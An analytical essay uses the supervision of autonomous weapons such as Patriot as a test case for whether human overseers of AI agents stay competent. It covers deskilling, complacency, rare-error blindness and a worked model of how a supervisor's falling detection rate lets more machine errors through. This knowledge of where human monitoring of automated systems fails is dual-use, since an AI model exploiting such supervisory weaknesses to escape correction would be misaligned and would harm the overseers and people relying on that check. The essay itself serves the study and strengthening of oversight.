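# Supervising autonomous weapons as a test of whether overseers of AI stay competent

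## What does a supervisor of an autonomous weapon do, and what would staying competent mean?

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can select targets and fire at them without further action by an operator. Armed forces have used such weapons since the 1980s, chiefly to defend bases and ships against attacks that may be too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. Most of these weapons have a human supervisor who watches the machine and can stop it, but on most days has no reason to. Engineers and psychologists have therefore long asked whether a person who mostly watches can still judge the machine when it goes wrong. The same question now arises for people who oversee AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. The military record on this question is among the longest available.

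### Supervisory control

The supervisor of an autonomous weapon does what engineers call supervisory control, which means directing and monitoring a machine that carries out the task itself, and stepping in when needed. The work starts before any target appears, when commanders decide where to use the weapon, for how long and against what kinds of target. Once the weapon is running, the supervisor reads the display, compares it with information from elsewhere (such as a report of friendly aircraft nearby) and halts an engagement that looks wrong. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, treats monitoring and overriding as the two basic means of control that an interface gives an operator. They matter most when the limits set in advance fail or conditions on the ground no longer match the plan.

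Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, drew on more than 35 years of work as an engineering psychologist with the US Army's Patriot air defence system, which has been in service since January 1984. The system shows how supervision can vary, because a crew can run it in two modes. The radar detects and classifies an object. The crew then adds what it knows from outside sources and applies the rules of engagement before the decision to fire. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise the engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator halts it. In both modes the crew can still abort the missile in flight.

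Specialists say that the operator is "in the loop" in semi-automatic mode and "on the loop" in automatic mode. If the operator does nothing, the weapon doesn't fire in semi-automatic mode but does in automatic mode. A distracted or undecided crew may therefore let an incoming missile through in semi-automatic mode, or let the system fire on a friendly aircraft in automatic mode. An operator on the loop also has to notice the error unprompted, whereas in semi-automatic mode the machine stops and waits for an answer.

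Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the early 1970s that engineers built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in cluttered airspace where mistaken identity is much more likely. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is nearly all-or-none and gives the crew few chances to influence an engagement once the computer has begun it. The Army at first told crews not to use it, but in the 1991 Gulf War they switched to automatic to engage Iraqi Scuds, because ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too short for a person to take part in each step. The speed of these engagements also made the computer's work hard to check.

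### Which weapons count as autonomous

The definition at the start of this section follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which updates a directive first issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The category includes weapons that a supervisor can override, which the department calls operator-supervised autonomous weapons. Their design must let the operator end an engagement before the weapon does unacceptable damage. Patriot in automatic mode fits that description.

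A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, should engage only targets that an operator has selected. These may be single targets or a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a whole type of aircraft. The weapon may still find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected and time the shot. Software that only recommends targets therefore does not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon, however strongly it shapes what the operator sees. Puscas makes the same distinction, writing that a system that uses machine learning to detect a target but leaves a person to decide whether to engage is not autonomous as such.

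In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argue for moving that line. They say officials still picture a drone or a missile when they apply the definition, while software that assigns targets to many drones at once increasingly makes the lethal decision. They would count any software agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention as an autonomous weapon. That wording would still exclude a program that waits for approval, although they also want the directive to cover any military agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader. The distinction is worth keeping here because a person who approves recommendations judges each one before anything has happened, while the supervisor of an autonomous weapon may have to catch a launch that is already under way.

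Labels such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" are a poor guide to what a person actually does. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone that its maker, Anduril, has marketed as having an operator on the loop. In a 2023 interview, Anduril's chief executive said that the operator must make the final call on each target, which puts that person in the loop. A Defense Department official told reporters, in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, pointed out that US policy does not require a human in the loop. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and leaves open what is appropriate. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum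 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days. Sharkey (2016), in *Staying in the loop*, proposed classifying weapons by the level of supervisory control that people have over them, which emphasizes what the human does.

### Competence and moral engagement

A competent supervisor knows the task and the current situation well enough to tell when the machine is wrong and what to do instead, and can act in time.

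A Patriot operator's knowledge of the task covers how aircraft and missiles behave, what the rules of engagement allow, and how the system classifies what it detects. Hawley describes Patriot's algorithms as brittle, meaning they are unreliable in unusual or ambiguous cases, which are the cases left to the crew. An operator who knows air defence well but doesn't know which cases the software is likely to misclassify will not know when to doubt it.

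Situation awareness means knowing what is happening now, what it means and what is likely to happen next. It is separate from expertise because it goes out of date within minutes. An expert returning from a break is still an expert, but for a while has little basis for a decision.

The ability to act in time depends on the controls, who has authority to use them, and how many seconds the engagement allows, as well as on the person. The legal options that Elliot Winter reports in JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* range from a power to cancel or suspend attacks, through "sufficient time for deliberation", to direct control at all times. Whichever a treaty adopted, a supervisor would need knowledge and awareness to make use of the time available. A fully skilled operator may still fail to intervene because there was too little time, so such a failure does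 not by itself show that skill has declined.

Moral engagement is distinct from competence. It means treating the machine's decision as one's own responsibility, attending to who may be harmed, and being ready to refuse. A conscientious recruit may feel responsible for every launch yet be unable to tell a false radar track from a real one. A highly proficient operator could also, at least in principle, come to regard the launches as the machine's doing. Rules cannot determine which attitude an operator has. The Department of Defense states that its personnel remain responsible for the use of AI, which establishes who is accountable for a mistake but not whether the person at the console feels accountable. Competence and engagement may still affect each other over time, and the philosopher Shannon Vallor has argued that moral judgement is a skill people build by practice.

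### Deskilling and the ironies of automation

Deskilling means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine has taken over the work that built it. Reskilling means gaining different skills that the new role demands, such as recognising the conditions in which a classifier tends to fail. The new skills may or may not make up for the old ones.

Automation bias, which is often confused with deskilling, means accepting a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. An operator whose skills are intact can do either. A competent supervisor also has to avoid the opposite error and know when to leave the machine alone. Hawley notes that a crew that distrusts the automation and keeps interfering with it may be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack.

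The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of how automation erodes skill in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about chemical and power plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. By an irony, she means an outcome directly opposite to what one would expect. For example, designers automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave that operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hard ones.

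The job left to the supervisor also gives little practice in the skills it requires. Bainbridge observed that an experienced plant operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while a novice overshoots and sets it swinging around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like the novice when taking over. Operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, when they need more skill than usual. Mental skills also depend on practice. People readily recall only what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching does not replace. Operators also need time to understand the current state of the process, which they don't have when an alarm calls them to the controls. Those who controlled plants by hand would come in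 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

A person monitoring a computer cannot check its decisions in real time if the organisation installed it because it decides better and faster than people do. The person can at most judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". She also suggested that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a human, may require the largest investment in training, because operators no longer learn from the work.

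Her paper is a five-page argument based on earlier studies, and some of its claims are better supported than others. The studies of smooth and clumsy control compared experienced operators with inexperienced ones, but did not follow experts through years of monitoring. Her most far-reaching point was that the first supervisors of automated plants relied on skills they had learned from manual work, which their successors would never have. She presented this as a concern about the future.

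### What would count as evidence

Weapons offer a chance to check that concern. Patriot has been in service for more than forty years, long enough for operators who started on older, less automated systems to be replaced by people who never worked on them. Because errors can kill, they lead to formal investigations. After Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the Army held a board of inquiry, and its research laboratory separately studied the human factors. Few supervisors in civilian workplaces have been studied so closely. The evidence is limited, though, because real engagements are rare and each happens under different conditions.

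To show deskilling, a researcher would ideally test how well operators judge radar tracks without the machine's help, once before they begin supervising and again a year later. Similar operators who spent the year doing the task by hand would take the same tests. The next best design is to compare crews who run the same system but were trained differently, using the same scenarios, including some with faults new to both groups. Either design should test the parts of competence separately. If operators identify a false track when they have unlimited time but miss it at combat speed, they still have the knowledge and something else is causing the error. It would also help to know how often crews made the same mistakes on older systems, since people who do a task by hand also make mistakes.

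Training records are a weak substitute for testing whether supervisors are still competent. The Department of Defense requires the services to certify that operators have had the training they need to exercise judgement, and to review that training periodically. But a certificate shows only that someone met a standard on one day. According to Hawley, Patriot training before 2003 focused on getting crews certified, and success meant completing drills that crews could perform by rote.

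A single accident is even weaker evidence, because it doesn't show whether the operators lost a skill or were never taught it. Hawley reports that after 1991 the Army cut training for Patriot operators and crews and staffed the system with less experienced people, so a crew that misjudged a track in 2003 may never have had the skill. Automation could still be partly to blame. According to Hawley, one of the most common myths about it is that it lets an organisation manage with less human expertise, and an army that believes this will train people less. But budgets and personnel rules can also leave a crew inexperienced, and Hawley blames routine Army postings for moving operators on before they become proficient. The remedy also depends on the cause, because operators whose skill has faded need regular practice, while those who never had it need a longer course. To tell which happened, an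 investigator would need to know what the same operators could do when they first took the job.

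## Can a person judge decisions they no longer make themselves?

Bainbridge worried that later generations of supervisors would never have done the work by hand. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, argued that military supervisors in that position would not be qualified to overrule the machine. Vallor was writing about moral judgement, such as whether an attack is proportionate, but the argument applies equally to technical judgement, such as whether an object on a radar screen is a missile. The dispute over this argument has relied mostly on examples and analogies, with little testing of real supervisors.

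### Vallor's argument

Vallor works in virtue ethics, a tradition going back to Aristotle that holds that people build good character through practice. A person becomes honest by telling the truth many times, at first with guidance from someone who is already honest, and gradually learns whom to tell, when and how much. Aristotle called the judgement behind such choices *phronesis*, or practical wisdom. Skill is only part of virtue, since a person can see what is right and still not do it. But people who lack the skill will get things wrong even with good intentions. Vallor calls the loss of such skills from a profession "moral deskilling".

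The argument about supervisors comes from a thought experiment. A program defends government networks, and whenever it detects an intrusion it asks a human to approve or reject a counterattack. Vallor assumes for the sake of argument that the program is good at choosing a just response, then asks how anyone would become qualified to reject one. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A person is fit to override a decision only if they have expertise in making decisions of the same or a similar kind.
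2. People gain that expertise only by making such decisions repeatedly, learning from their successes and mistakes, and taking correction from those who already have it.
3. Once a machine makes the decisions, people in the profession no longer make them regularly.
4. Later supervisors will therefore lack the expertise, and will not be fit to override the machine.

Vallor's argument goes further than Bainbridge's because it includes a claim about who deserves authority. A Patriot operator has the legal power to abort a missile no matter how little they know. Vallor argues that someone without the expertise isn't worthy of that power, and in practice their vetoes might be little better than guesses.

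Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, quotes a stricter 2015 version of the argument, in which Vallor writes that a supervisor "must have more experience and practical wisdom than the supervisee". By that standard, nobody could properly supervise a machine with better judgement than their own. The 2013 version is easier to defend, because a veteran who is less accurate than the machine overall may still recognise some of its worst mistakes.

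Vallor argues that supervising a machine gives people limited practice at making its decisions themselves, because approving or vetoing decisions takes a much narrower set of skills than making them. Some systems in use in 2013 gave the operator only a fraction of a second to veto, which left no time to investigate what was happening on the ground. Military planners also expected one person to supervise dozens or hundreds of drones at once. Vallor suggests that such a supervisor may have less discretion than an air traffic controller. But the amount of practice depends on how the job is designed. An officer with an hour and a full intelligence file for each strike would get far more practice at weighing whether to strike.

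Vallor thinks that good snap decisions depend on expertise, because an expert can see the right course quickly without working through formal principles. So the fact that soldiers have always had to make snap decisions doesn't show that automation takes little away. Rules of engagement don't remove the need for experts, since someone has to apply the rules to cases their drafters did not foresee. Not every officer has this ability, and Vallor fears a chain of command in which nobody does.

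### Vallor's concessions and remedies

Vallor says that whether a technology causes deskilling is "an empirical question" that depends on how people use it. Computers, for example, freed many office workers from filing and copying and moved them to more demanding work. Armies can also weaken judgement without automation, by training officers to follow legal templates and decision trees.

Vallor doubts some of the obvious remedies. Armies could try to teach moral judgement to the engineers who program the weapons, but reading about the laws of war does not make anyone good at applying them. Simulators offer practice, but she finds it "highly questionable" that they have the moral weight of real situations. In the 2015 passage that Hovd quotes, she goes further and says that soldiers can acquire the military virtues only in war, not in a classroom or a simulator. This is hard to reconcile with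 the earlier paper's call for evidence, because researchers can measure how well simulator training transfers to real operations.

She favours automating only the decisions that people consistently get badly wrong, which would leave soldiers plenty of others to practise on. She also proposes using AI for "moral upskilling". A system could point out morally important features of a battlefield and leave the decision to the soldier, or compare a soldier's past decisions with the standards of restraint the army expects. The comparison would give soldiers the corrective feedback that her second premise requires, perhaps more than they get now.

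### Moral judgement learned in ordinary life

Hovd, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, objects that soldiers already have moral judgement when they enlist. On this view, military courage is one form of courage, and a reasonably decent recruit mainly has to learn to apply their existing character to new circumstances. Hovd accuses Vallor of treating military virtue as separate from other virtue and as something only war can teach. Most soldiers see too little combat to form habits from it, so their training must build on something they already have.

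The main example is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot whom Vallor had also presented as a model of military virtue. On 16 March 1968, US soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in the Vietnamese village of Son My, in the My Lai massacre. Thompson realised what was happening and landed his helicopter between the advancing troops and the fleeing villagers. Hovd traces Thompson's intervention to his upbringing in Georgia, where his family valued discipline and integrity and denounced the racism around them. Thompson had also been a boy scout and active in the Episcopal Church. Hovd asks why a background like this could prepare someone for My Lai but not for supervising autonomous weapons.

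Thompson's example shows that a person can recognise an atrocity without having practised that kind of decision in war. It doesn't show that ordinary life reliably teaches people to do so, because the soldiers who did the killing had also grown up as civilians. Thompson was also on the scene, and the wrong was plain once he saw it. The supervisor of an air-defence system sees a symbol that may be mislabelled, and can't tell from conscience that it represents an airliner. Hovd accepts that people in new roles may need to learn new practical skills and understand the situation. The reply is therefore stronger on moral engagement than on competence, where Vallor's question about practice remains open.

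Hovd's second objection is about civilian control of the armed forces. If only people with experience of war can judge military conduct, the US Congress is no better placed to oversee the army than Vallor's supervisors are to oversee their machines. One answer is that Congress sets budgets and rules, questions officers afterwards and can call expert witnesses, but doesn't have to stop a missile in flight. Vallor could limit her first premise to decisions that one person must judge alone and quickly. Her argument would then be compatible with civilian control, but it would also allow people with no experience of the task to oversee machines as Congress oversees the army, by reviewing their record over months.

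### Deskilling in institutions

Hovd thinks deskilling is a real danger but expects to find it mainly in institutions. How skilled a person is depends partly on their surroundings. When a basketball league changes its rules, a star player may become less effective without losing any ability. New weapons can similarly change what an army does until its members' sense of right and wrong no longer fits.

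Hovd uses the American drone campaign as an example. Drones made air strikes cheaper and removed the risk to pilots, so the United States could carry out many more. Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, argued that nothing about the technology as such made it unlawful. Hovd objects that this leaves out scale. Each strike may look proportionate to the person reviewing it, while the people below live in constant fear of the drones. An operator who sees one strike at a time cannot see that harm, so military leaders' judgement is most at risk.

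Hovd also sees little wrong with moving moral knowledge from soldiers' heads into procedures and the design of machines, provided the institution keeps it. This challenges Vallor's assumption that the individual supervisor must have the expertise. Hovd's approach suits decisions that an institution can make in advance, such as where a weapon may operate. It helps less when the procedures fail, because a particular person then has to notice and know what to do. The drone case is also an interpretation, which Hovd introduces with "arguably". American leaders may never have known how to judge a campaign of that size, in which case they had no skill to lose.

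### Is deskilling the right concept?

Guha and Galliott (2023), in *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, agree that the question is critically important but doubt that deskilling is the right concept for investigating it. They add that writers on the subject confuse the warrior with the soldier and have a highly speculative picture of autonomous weapons.

The history of the word "deskilling" gives some support to the doubt about the concept. Hovd traces the word to Harry Braverman, who described in 1974 how factory managers split skilled trades into small, simple tasks. Managers and engineers took over knowledge that had belonged to craftsmen, and workers lost control over their work. In Braverman's account somebody still has the skill, whereas Vallor fears that in time nobody will. But Vallor's practical worry remains whatever the problem is called, because a supervisor who can't tell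 a good decision from a bad one is dangerous.

Biggar (2023), in *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that skills change but denies that they decline overall, describing drone pilots as "differently skilled, not de-skilled". Armies have long included people who never needed the physical courage of front-line troops, and Biggar sees drone pilots as another such group. They gain experience with every decision, and fear and anger are less likely to distort their judgement because they are safe. This is a good answer to the claim that distance alone ruins judgement, but it doesn't address Vallor's argument about supervisors, because drone pilots still decide whether to fire and so still get the practice.

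In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, the legal scholar Güneysu (2026) defends Vallor against these critics. Güneysu answers Biggar that a person can be "differently skilled" and still be less skilled than before. In reply to Guha and Galliott, Güneysu argues that the fear of deskilling would be speculative if it rested on military cases alone, but that researchers have documented deskilling in other professions, such as nursing. This evidence makes the fear more plausible, but it does not show how large the effect would be in an army, because nurses who work with automated monitors do not have to decide within seconds whether to stop a missile.

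Güneysu's restatement also adds a mechanism, taken from Herbert Kelman's 1973 analysis of how people come to take part in massacres. Kelman identified three processes: authorization, routinization and dehumanization. Applied to autonomous weapons, authorization means that operators come to see a machine with a run of successes as a seasoned veteran, so they treat its recommendations as orders and stop feeling personally responsible. Routinization turns killing into a series of calculated steps, which a superior would find very hard to audit and would see no point in auditing, because the machine seems to perform so well. Dehumanization means that the people killed are treated as numbers.

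Vallor worries that supervisors cannot judge the machine because they have never practised, whereas Güneysu worries that they may be able to judge it but see no reason to try. Practice at making decisions by hand would do little for the supervisors Güneysu has in mind. Güneysu suggests that early signs of moral deskilling have appeared among Israeli soldiers in Gaza, some of whom mocked the dead and bereaved. But the AI systems Güneysu describes there proposed targets for people to approve, and Güneysu also blames permissive rules of engagement and the gap in power between the two sides. Güneysu says that further research must establish how much of the dehumanization is due to AI.

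Ringquist and Thompson (2026), two instructors at the US Army's staff college, draw on Aristotle to reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They argue that repeatedly deferring to a machine forms a habit, just as repeatedly deliberating does, and that the habit of deferring can weaken an officer's judgement even if the machine's advice is more accurate than the officer's own decision would have been. They also say that officers who routinely ignore tools that would improve their decisions lack prudence. Their argument is about how character forms, and they decline to assess whether any particular commanders have lost moral skill.

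### Checking and doing

A more general objection to the first premise is that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. If so, a supervisor might be able to judge decisions without ever having learned to make them.

Arithmetic provides the clearest cases of people being able to judge work they don't do themselves. To check that 268 and 457 make 725, a person can subtract 457 from 725 and see if 268 is left. This takes about as much effort as the addition, but anyone who knows the rules of arithmetic can do it, even without bookkeeping experience. For other problems, checking is far quicker than doing the work. Someone looking for two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 may need more than twenty trial divisions to find them, but can confirm that 83 times 97 is 8,051 with a single multiplication. Computers can likewise check long mathematical proofs because each step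 either follows the rules or doesn't.

Now suppose that an air-defence system labels a radar track as a hostile missile. The radar screen doesn't show what the object is, or what its pilot intends if it has one, whereas a sum can be checked using only the numbers on the page and the rules of arithmetic. To confirm the label, the supervisor has to weigh the same speed, height, heading and identification signals the system has already weighed, and may have only seconds to do it. Checking then means doing the task again under worse conditions, so Vallor's premise looks right in this case.

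Rejecting the system's label for a track can be easier than confirming it. One fact the system didn't have may be enough, such as another unit's report that a friendly aircraft is on that course. It also helps to know where the system tends to fail, which an operator could learn by studying recorded errors, without ever having classified tracks by hand. So a supervisor needs some expertise about the machine, which Vallor's first premise leaves out. This knowledge helps only when an error resembles past ones or conflicts with outside information. Even then, the supervisor has to decide whether a suspicion justifies holding fire on what may be a real missile.

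Many moral decisions are harder still to check. Biggar points out that the amount of risk to civilians an attack may justify depends on the importance of the objective, the alternatives available and the political consequences, so nobody can program a fixed number in advance. After an air-defence engagement, investigators can often find out what the object was, but no such discovery will settle whether a strike was proportionate if experienced officers disagree. A supervisor with little experience could still stop a flagrant violation, such as an attack on people who have plainly surrendered, but in closer cases supervisors have to form their own judgement in order to check the machine's.

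### Would better outcomes justify the handover?

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, points to how badly people behave in war and argues that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It feels no anger or fear, and it can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. Designers can also build it to avoid "scenario fulfillment", the human tendency under stress to bend new information to fit existing beliefs, which may have contributed to the US Navy's shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988.

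Arkin's evidence about people comes from a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect. Although they reported having ethics training, 28 per cent of soldiers and 31 per cent of marines had faced ethical situations they did not know how to respond to.

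The same report bears on Vallor's claims about practice. Soldiers who had seen a lot of combat were nearly twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those who had seen little. This correlation comes from self-reports, but it fits poorly with the idea that war is where soldiers learn moral skill. It fits the 2013 premise better, because that premise requires correction as well as practice. More than a quarter of soldiers and a third of marines did not agree that their officers and sergeants had made clear that they must not mistreat noncombatants.

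In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin (2013) concluded that if robots could outperform soldiers in this respect, there might be a "moral imperative" to use them. But Arkin wanted robots to work alongside human soldiers in narrow, well-defined situations, and supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. The laboratory had tested its own system, a prototype, only in simulation. In a paper for the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2017), Arkin wrote that ethical autonomy might be usable in battle in "a decade or two".

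Vallor accepts that fewer civilian deaths must count in favour of autonomous weapons, and she grants Arkin's most hopeful predictions for the sake of argument. But she argues that moral skill has value in itself. Many people would regret a world in which nobody could make beautiful and useful things by hand, even if machines made them just as well, and Vallor thinks losing moral skill would be much worse. She also gives practical reasons for preserving it. Ideals such as honour and compassion separate soldiers from mercenaries and criminals in the eyes of others, help soldiers return to civilian life and make a lasting peace easier to build.

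These arguments don't depend on the claim about overriding machines. Even if a weapon never made a mistake and nobody needed to override it, Vallor would still object that soldiers had lost something of value. Arkin still needs people who can judge the use of force. To show that robots obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, somebody has to examine what each did and decide which attacks were lawful. These experts could work slowly and after the event, so they wouldn't have to be at the console.

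### What each side has to show

Vallor most needs to defend the first premise, that judging a decision takes experience of making similar ones. An experiment could test it by training two groups for the same number of hours. One group would classify radar tracks by hand, with feedback, while the other would review a machine's classifications and learn where it goes wrong. Both would then supervise the machine while it made errors, including kinds that neither group had seen in training. If the reviewers caught as many errors as the first group, with no more false alarms, the premise would be wrong for that task. If they caught as many of the familiar errors but fewer of the new ones, the premise would hold for new kinds of error, which are the cases where armies most need a supervisor.

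Critics who reject that premise have to show that something else can take the place of experience. Hovd points to the moral judgement that people bring from ordinary life. To test this, researchers could give new recruits and experienced officers the same proposed strikes, explain the technical facts to both, and compare which unlawful strikes each group refused. Testing Hovd's claim about institutions requires different evidence, such as whether commanders noticed the growing harm to civilians as the number of strikes rose. Biggar accepts that experience matters but has to show that supervisors still get enough of it, which means studying people whose machines choose the targets.

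Arkin needs evidence that robots obey the laws of war better than soldiers in the conditions where armies would use them. No experiment can refute Vallor's claim that moral skill is valuable in itself, but if the evidence for robots were conclusive, Vallor would have to say how many avoidable civilian deaths preserving that skill is worth.

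## Why is a machine that is rarely wrong harder to supervise?

Psychologists have found several reasons why even a supervisor who knows how to judge a decision may become more likely to miss a bad one as the machine improves. People who seldom see errors tend to watch less closely and need more evidence to believe something is wrong. They also get less practice at correcting errors and have better reason to trust the machine. The total number of mistakes may still fall, so it helps to distinguish how often the machine errs from how often the supervisor catches its errors.

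### Counting the errors that get through

Suppose a machine makes N decisions and gets a share p of them wrong, and the supervisor catches a share d of the wrong ones. Then:

missed errors = N × p × (1 − d)

The table applies this to an invented example with 10,000 decisions.

| Situation | p | d | Machine's errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older machine, alert supervisor | 1/50 | 0.7 | 200 | 140 | 60 |
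| Better machine, less alert supervisor | 1/1,000 | 0.3 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Better machine in new conditions, less alert supervisor | 1/20 | 0.3 | 500 | 150 | 350 |
| Better machine in new conditions, alert supervisor | 1/20 | 0.7 | 500 | 350 | 150 |

Over 10,000 decisions, the better machine cuts missed errors from 60 to 7, even though the supervisor now catches 30 per cent of errors instead of 70. An organisation that counts only missed errors will see a large improvement and no sign of the supervisor's decline. If the supervisor had stayed alert, 3 errors would have got through instead of 7, so in normal conditions the decline lets through only four more. But if conditions change, perhaps because an enemy starts using a decoy that is new to the machine, and the error rate p jumps to 1/20, the same decline lets through 200 more.

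A better machine does not always make up for a worse supervisor. If d, the share of errors the supervisor catches, falls from 0.7 to 0.3, the share missed rises from 0.3 to 0.7. Fewer errors will then get through only if the machine's error rate falls by more than a factor of 7/3, for example from 1/50 to below about 1/117.

The formula leaves out the correct decisions that a supervisor wrongly stops. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that oversight can itself introduce errors. They also say that catching errors depends on the overseer's ability, how detectable the errors are and how well the available interventions work. A low d may therefore reflect a bad display or a missing control rather than a poor supervisor. The example also assumes that d stays at 0.3 after conditions change, but a supervisor who starts seeing more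 errors might become more alert.

### Falling vigilance

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens, tends to decline the longer a person watches. Automation researchers also describe complacency, which means assuming without good reason that all is well and so failing to check. In the classic experiment, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), forty people used a flight simulator on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were much worse at catching the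 system's failures than those with alternating reliability.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail an experiment of the same design with 24 adults. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block, and the automation caught either 14 or 9 of them. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had drifted. After the fourth block, participants whose automation varied in reliability caught more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, while those whose automation was constant still did badly.

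In the last 20 minutes the researchers shut the automation off without warning, much as conditions suddenly worsen in the invented example. People who had worked with constant automation became more alert as errors multiplied and caught more malfunctions than before, but they did not catch up with the other group in that time.

The same experiment counts against a simple version of the claim that reliable machines are harder to supervise. Among participants with constant automation, those whose system missed 2 malfunctions in 16 did no worse than those whose system missed 7, which surprised Parasuraman and colleagues. The groups may have been too small to reveal a modest difference, and even the better system was far less reliable than a weapon that an army would trust. Still, the experiment shows only that people watch less closely when a machine behaves the same way all the time, not that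 they watch less closely the rarer its errors are.

Fatigue is also an incomplete explanation. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people whose only task was monitoring caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This suggests that people with several tasks had moved their attention to the ones that needed it. The instructions in the 1992 experiment, which were to focus on steering and fuel because the monitoring was automated, encouraged this. An air-defence operator who also handles radio traffic and reports is in a similar position. An operator who only monitors might do better for half an hour, but military watches last much longer.

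### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported this in 2005 after asking people to search images of baggage. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, the miss rate rose four-fold, according to the summary in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same tendency in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

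In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied much rarer targets, using data from millions of searches in a game where players look for illegal items. Players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The value of 0.3 for d in the invented example is therefore not extreme for an error that occurs once in a thousand decisions.

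A person may miss a target because they can't tell it from its surroundings, or because they want more evidence before they report it. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such decisions, calls the ability to tell the difference "sensitivity" and the amount of evidence required the "criterion". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out which of the two changes when targets are rare. People raised their criterion by a very large amount (a standardised effect of 1.8), but there was no reliable change in sensitivity. Experts and novices did not differ reliably. The true shift in criterion is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported larger effects than big ones, a common sign that weak results went unpublished.

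A supervisor whose criterion has risen can still tell false tracks from real ones but has become reluctant to report the false ones. This differs from deskilling because the criterion should fall again if errors became frequent, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the misses, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, though they also increased false alarms.

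Laboratory studies may overstate how much supervisors who seldom learn whether they were right shift toward reporting that nothing is there. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift was larger when people received feedback after every trial. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, which strengthens the habit of saying so. In some tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback, they instead begin to report the rare category more readily. A supervisor who approves a thousand classifications and never learns what the objects were may be closer to that situation.

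Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that people who rarely find a target miss some because they get used to answering quickly, and that they miss far fewer if they can correct a response. A Patriot crew has a short time to correct its decision while its missile is in flight. But visual search is only a partial model of supervision, because the people in these studies looked for a known object in a picture, whereas a supervisor has to decide whether a machine has mislabelled something.

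### Less practice at correcting errors

The supervisor of a reliable machine also has fewer errors to learn from. If the supervisor in the invented example handles 100 decisions a day, the older machine makes two errors a day and the better machine makes one every ten days. The supervisor of the better machine catches only 30 per cent of its errors, so they correct one about every 33 days. Bainbridge's argument that monitoring gives little practice in taking over therefore applies more strongly as the machine improves.

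Laboratory evidence for this is thin, mainly because the experiments are too short for skills to fade. In a separate experiment for the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had 24 young adults do three simulated flight tasks by hand, then automated one for ten minutes before returning it to manual control. They repeated this cycle four times and found no lasting loss of performance after the switch back. That is reassuring about short breaks, but the worry about supervisors is over breaks of months or years.

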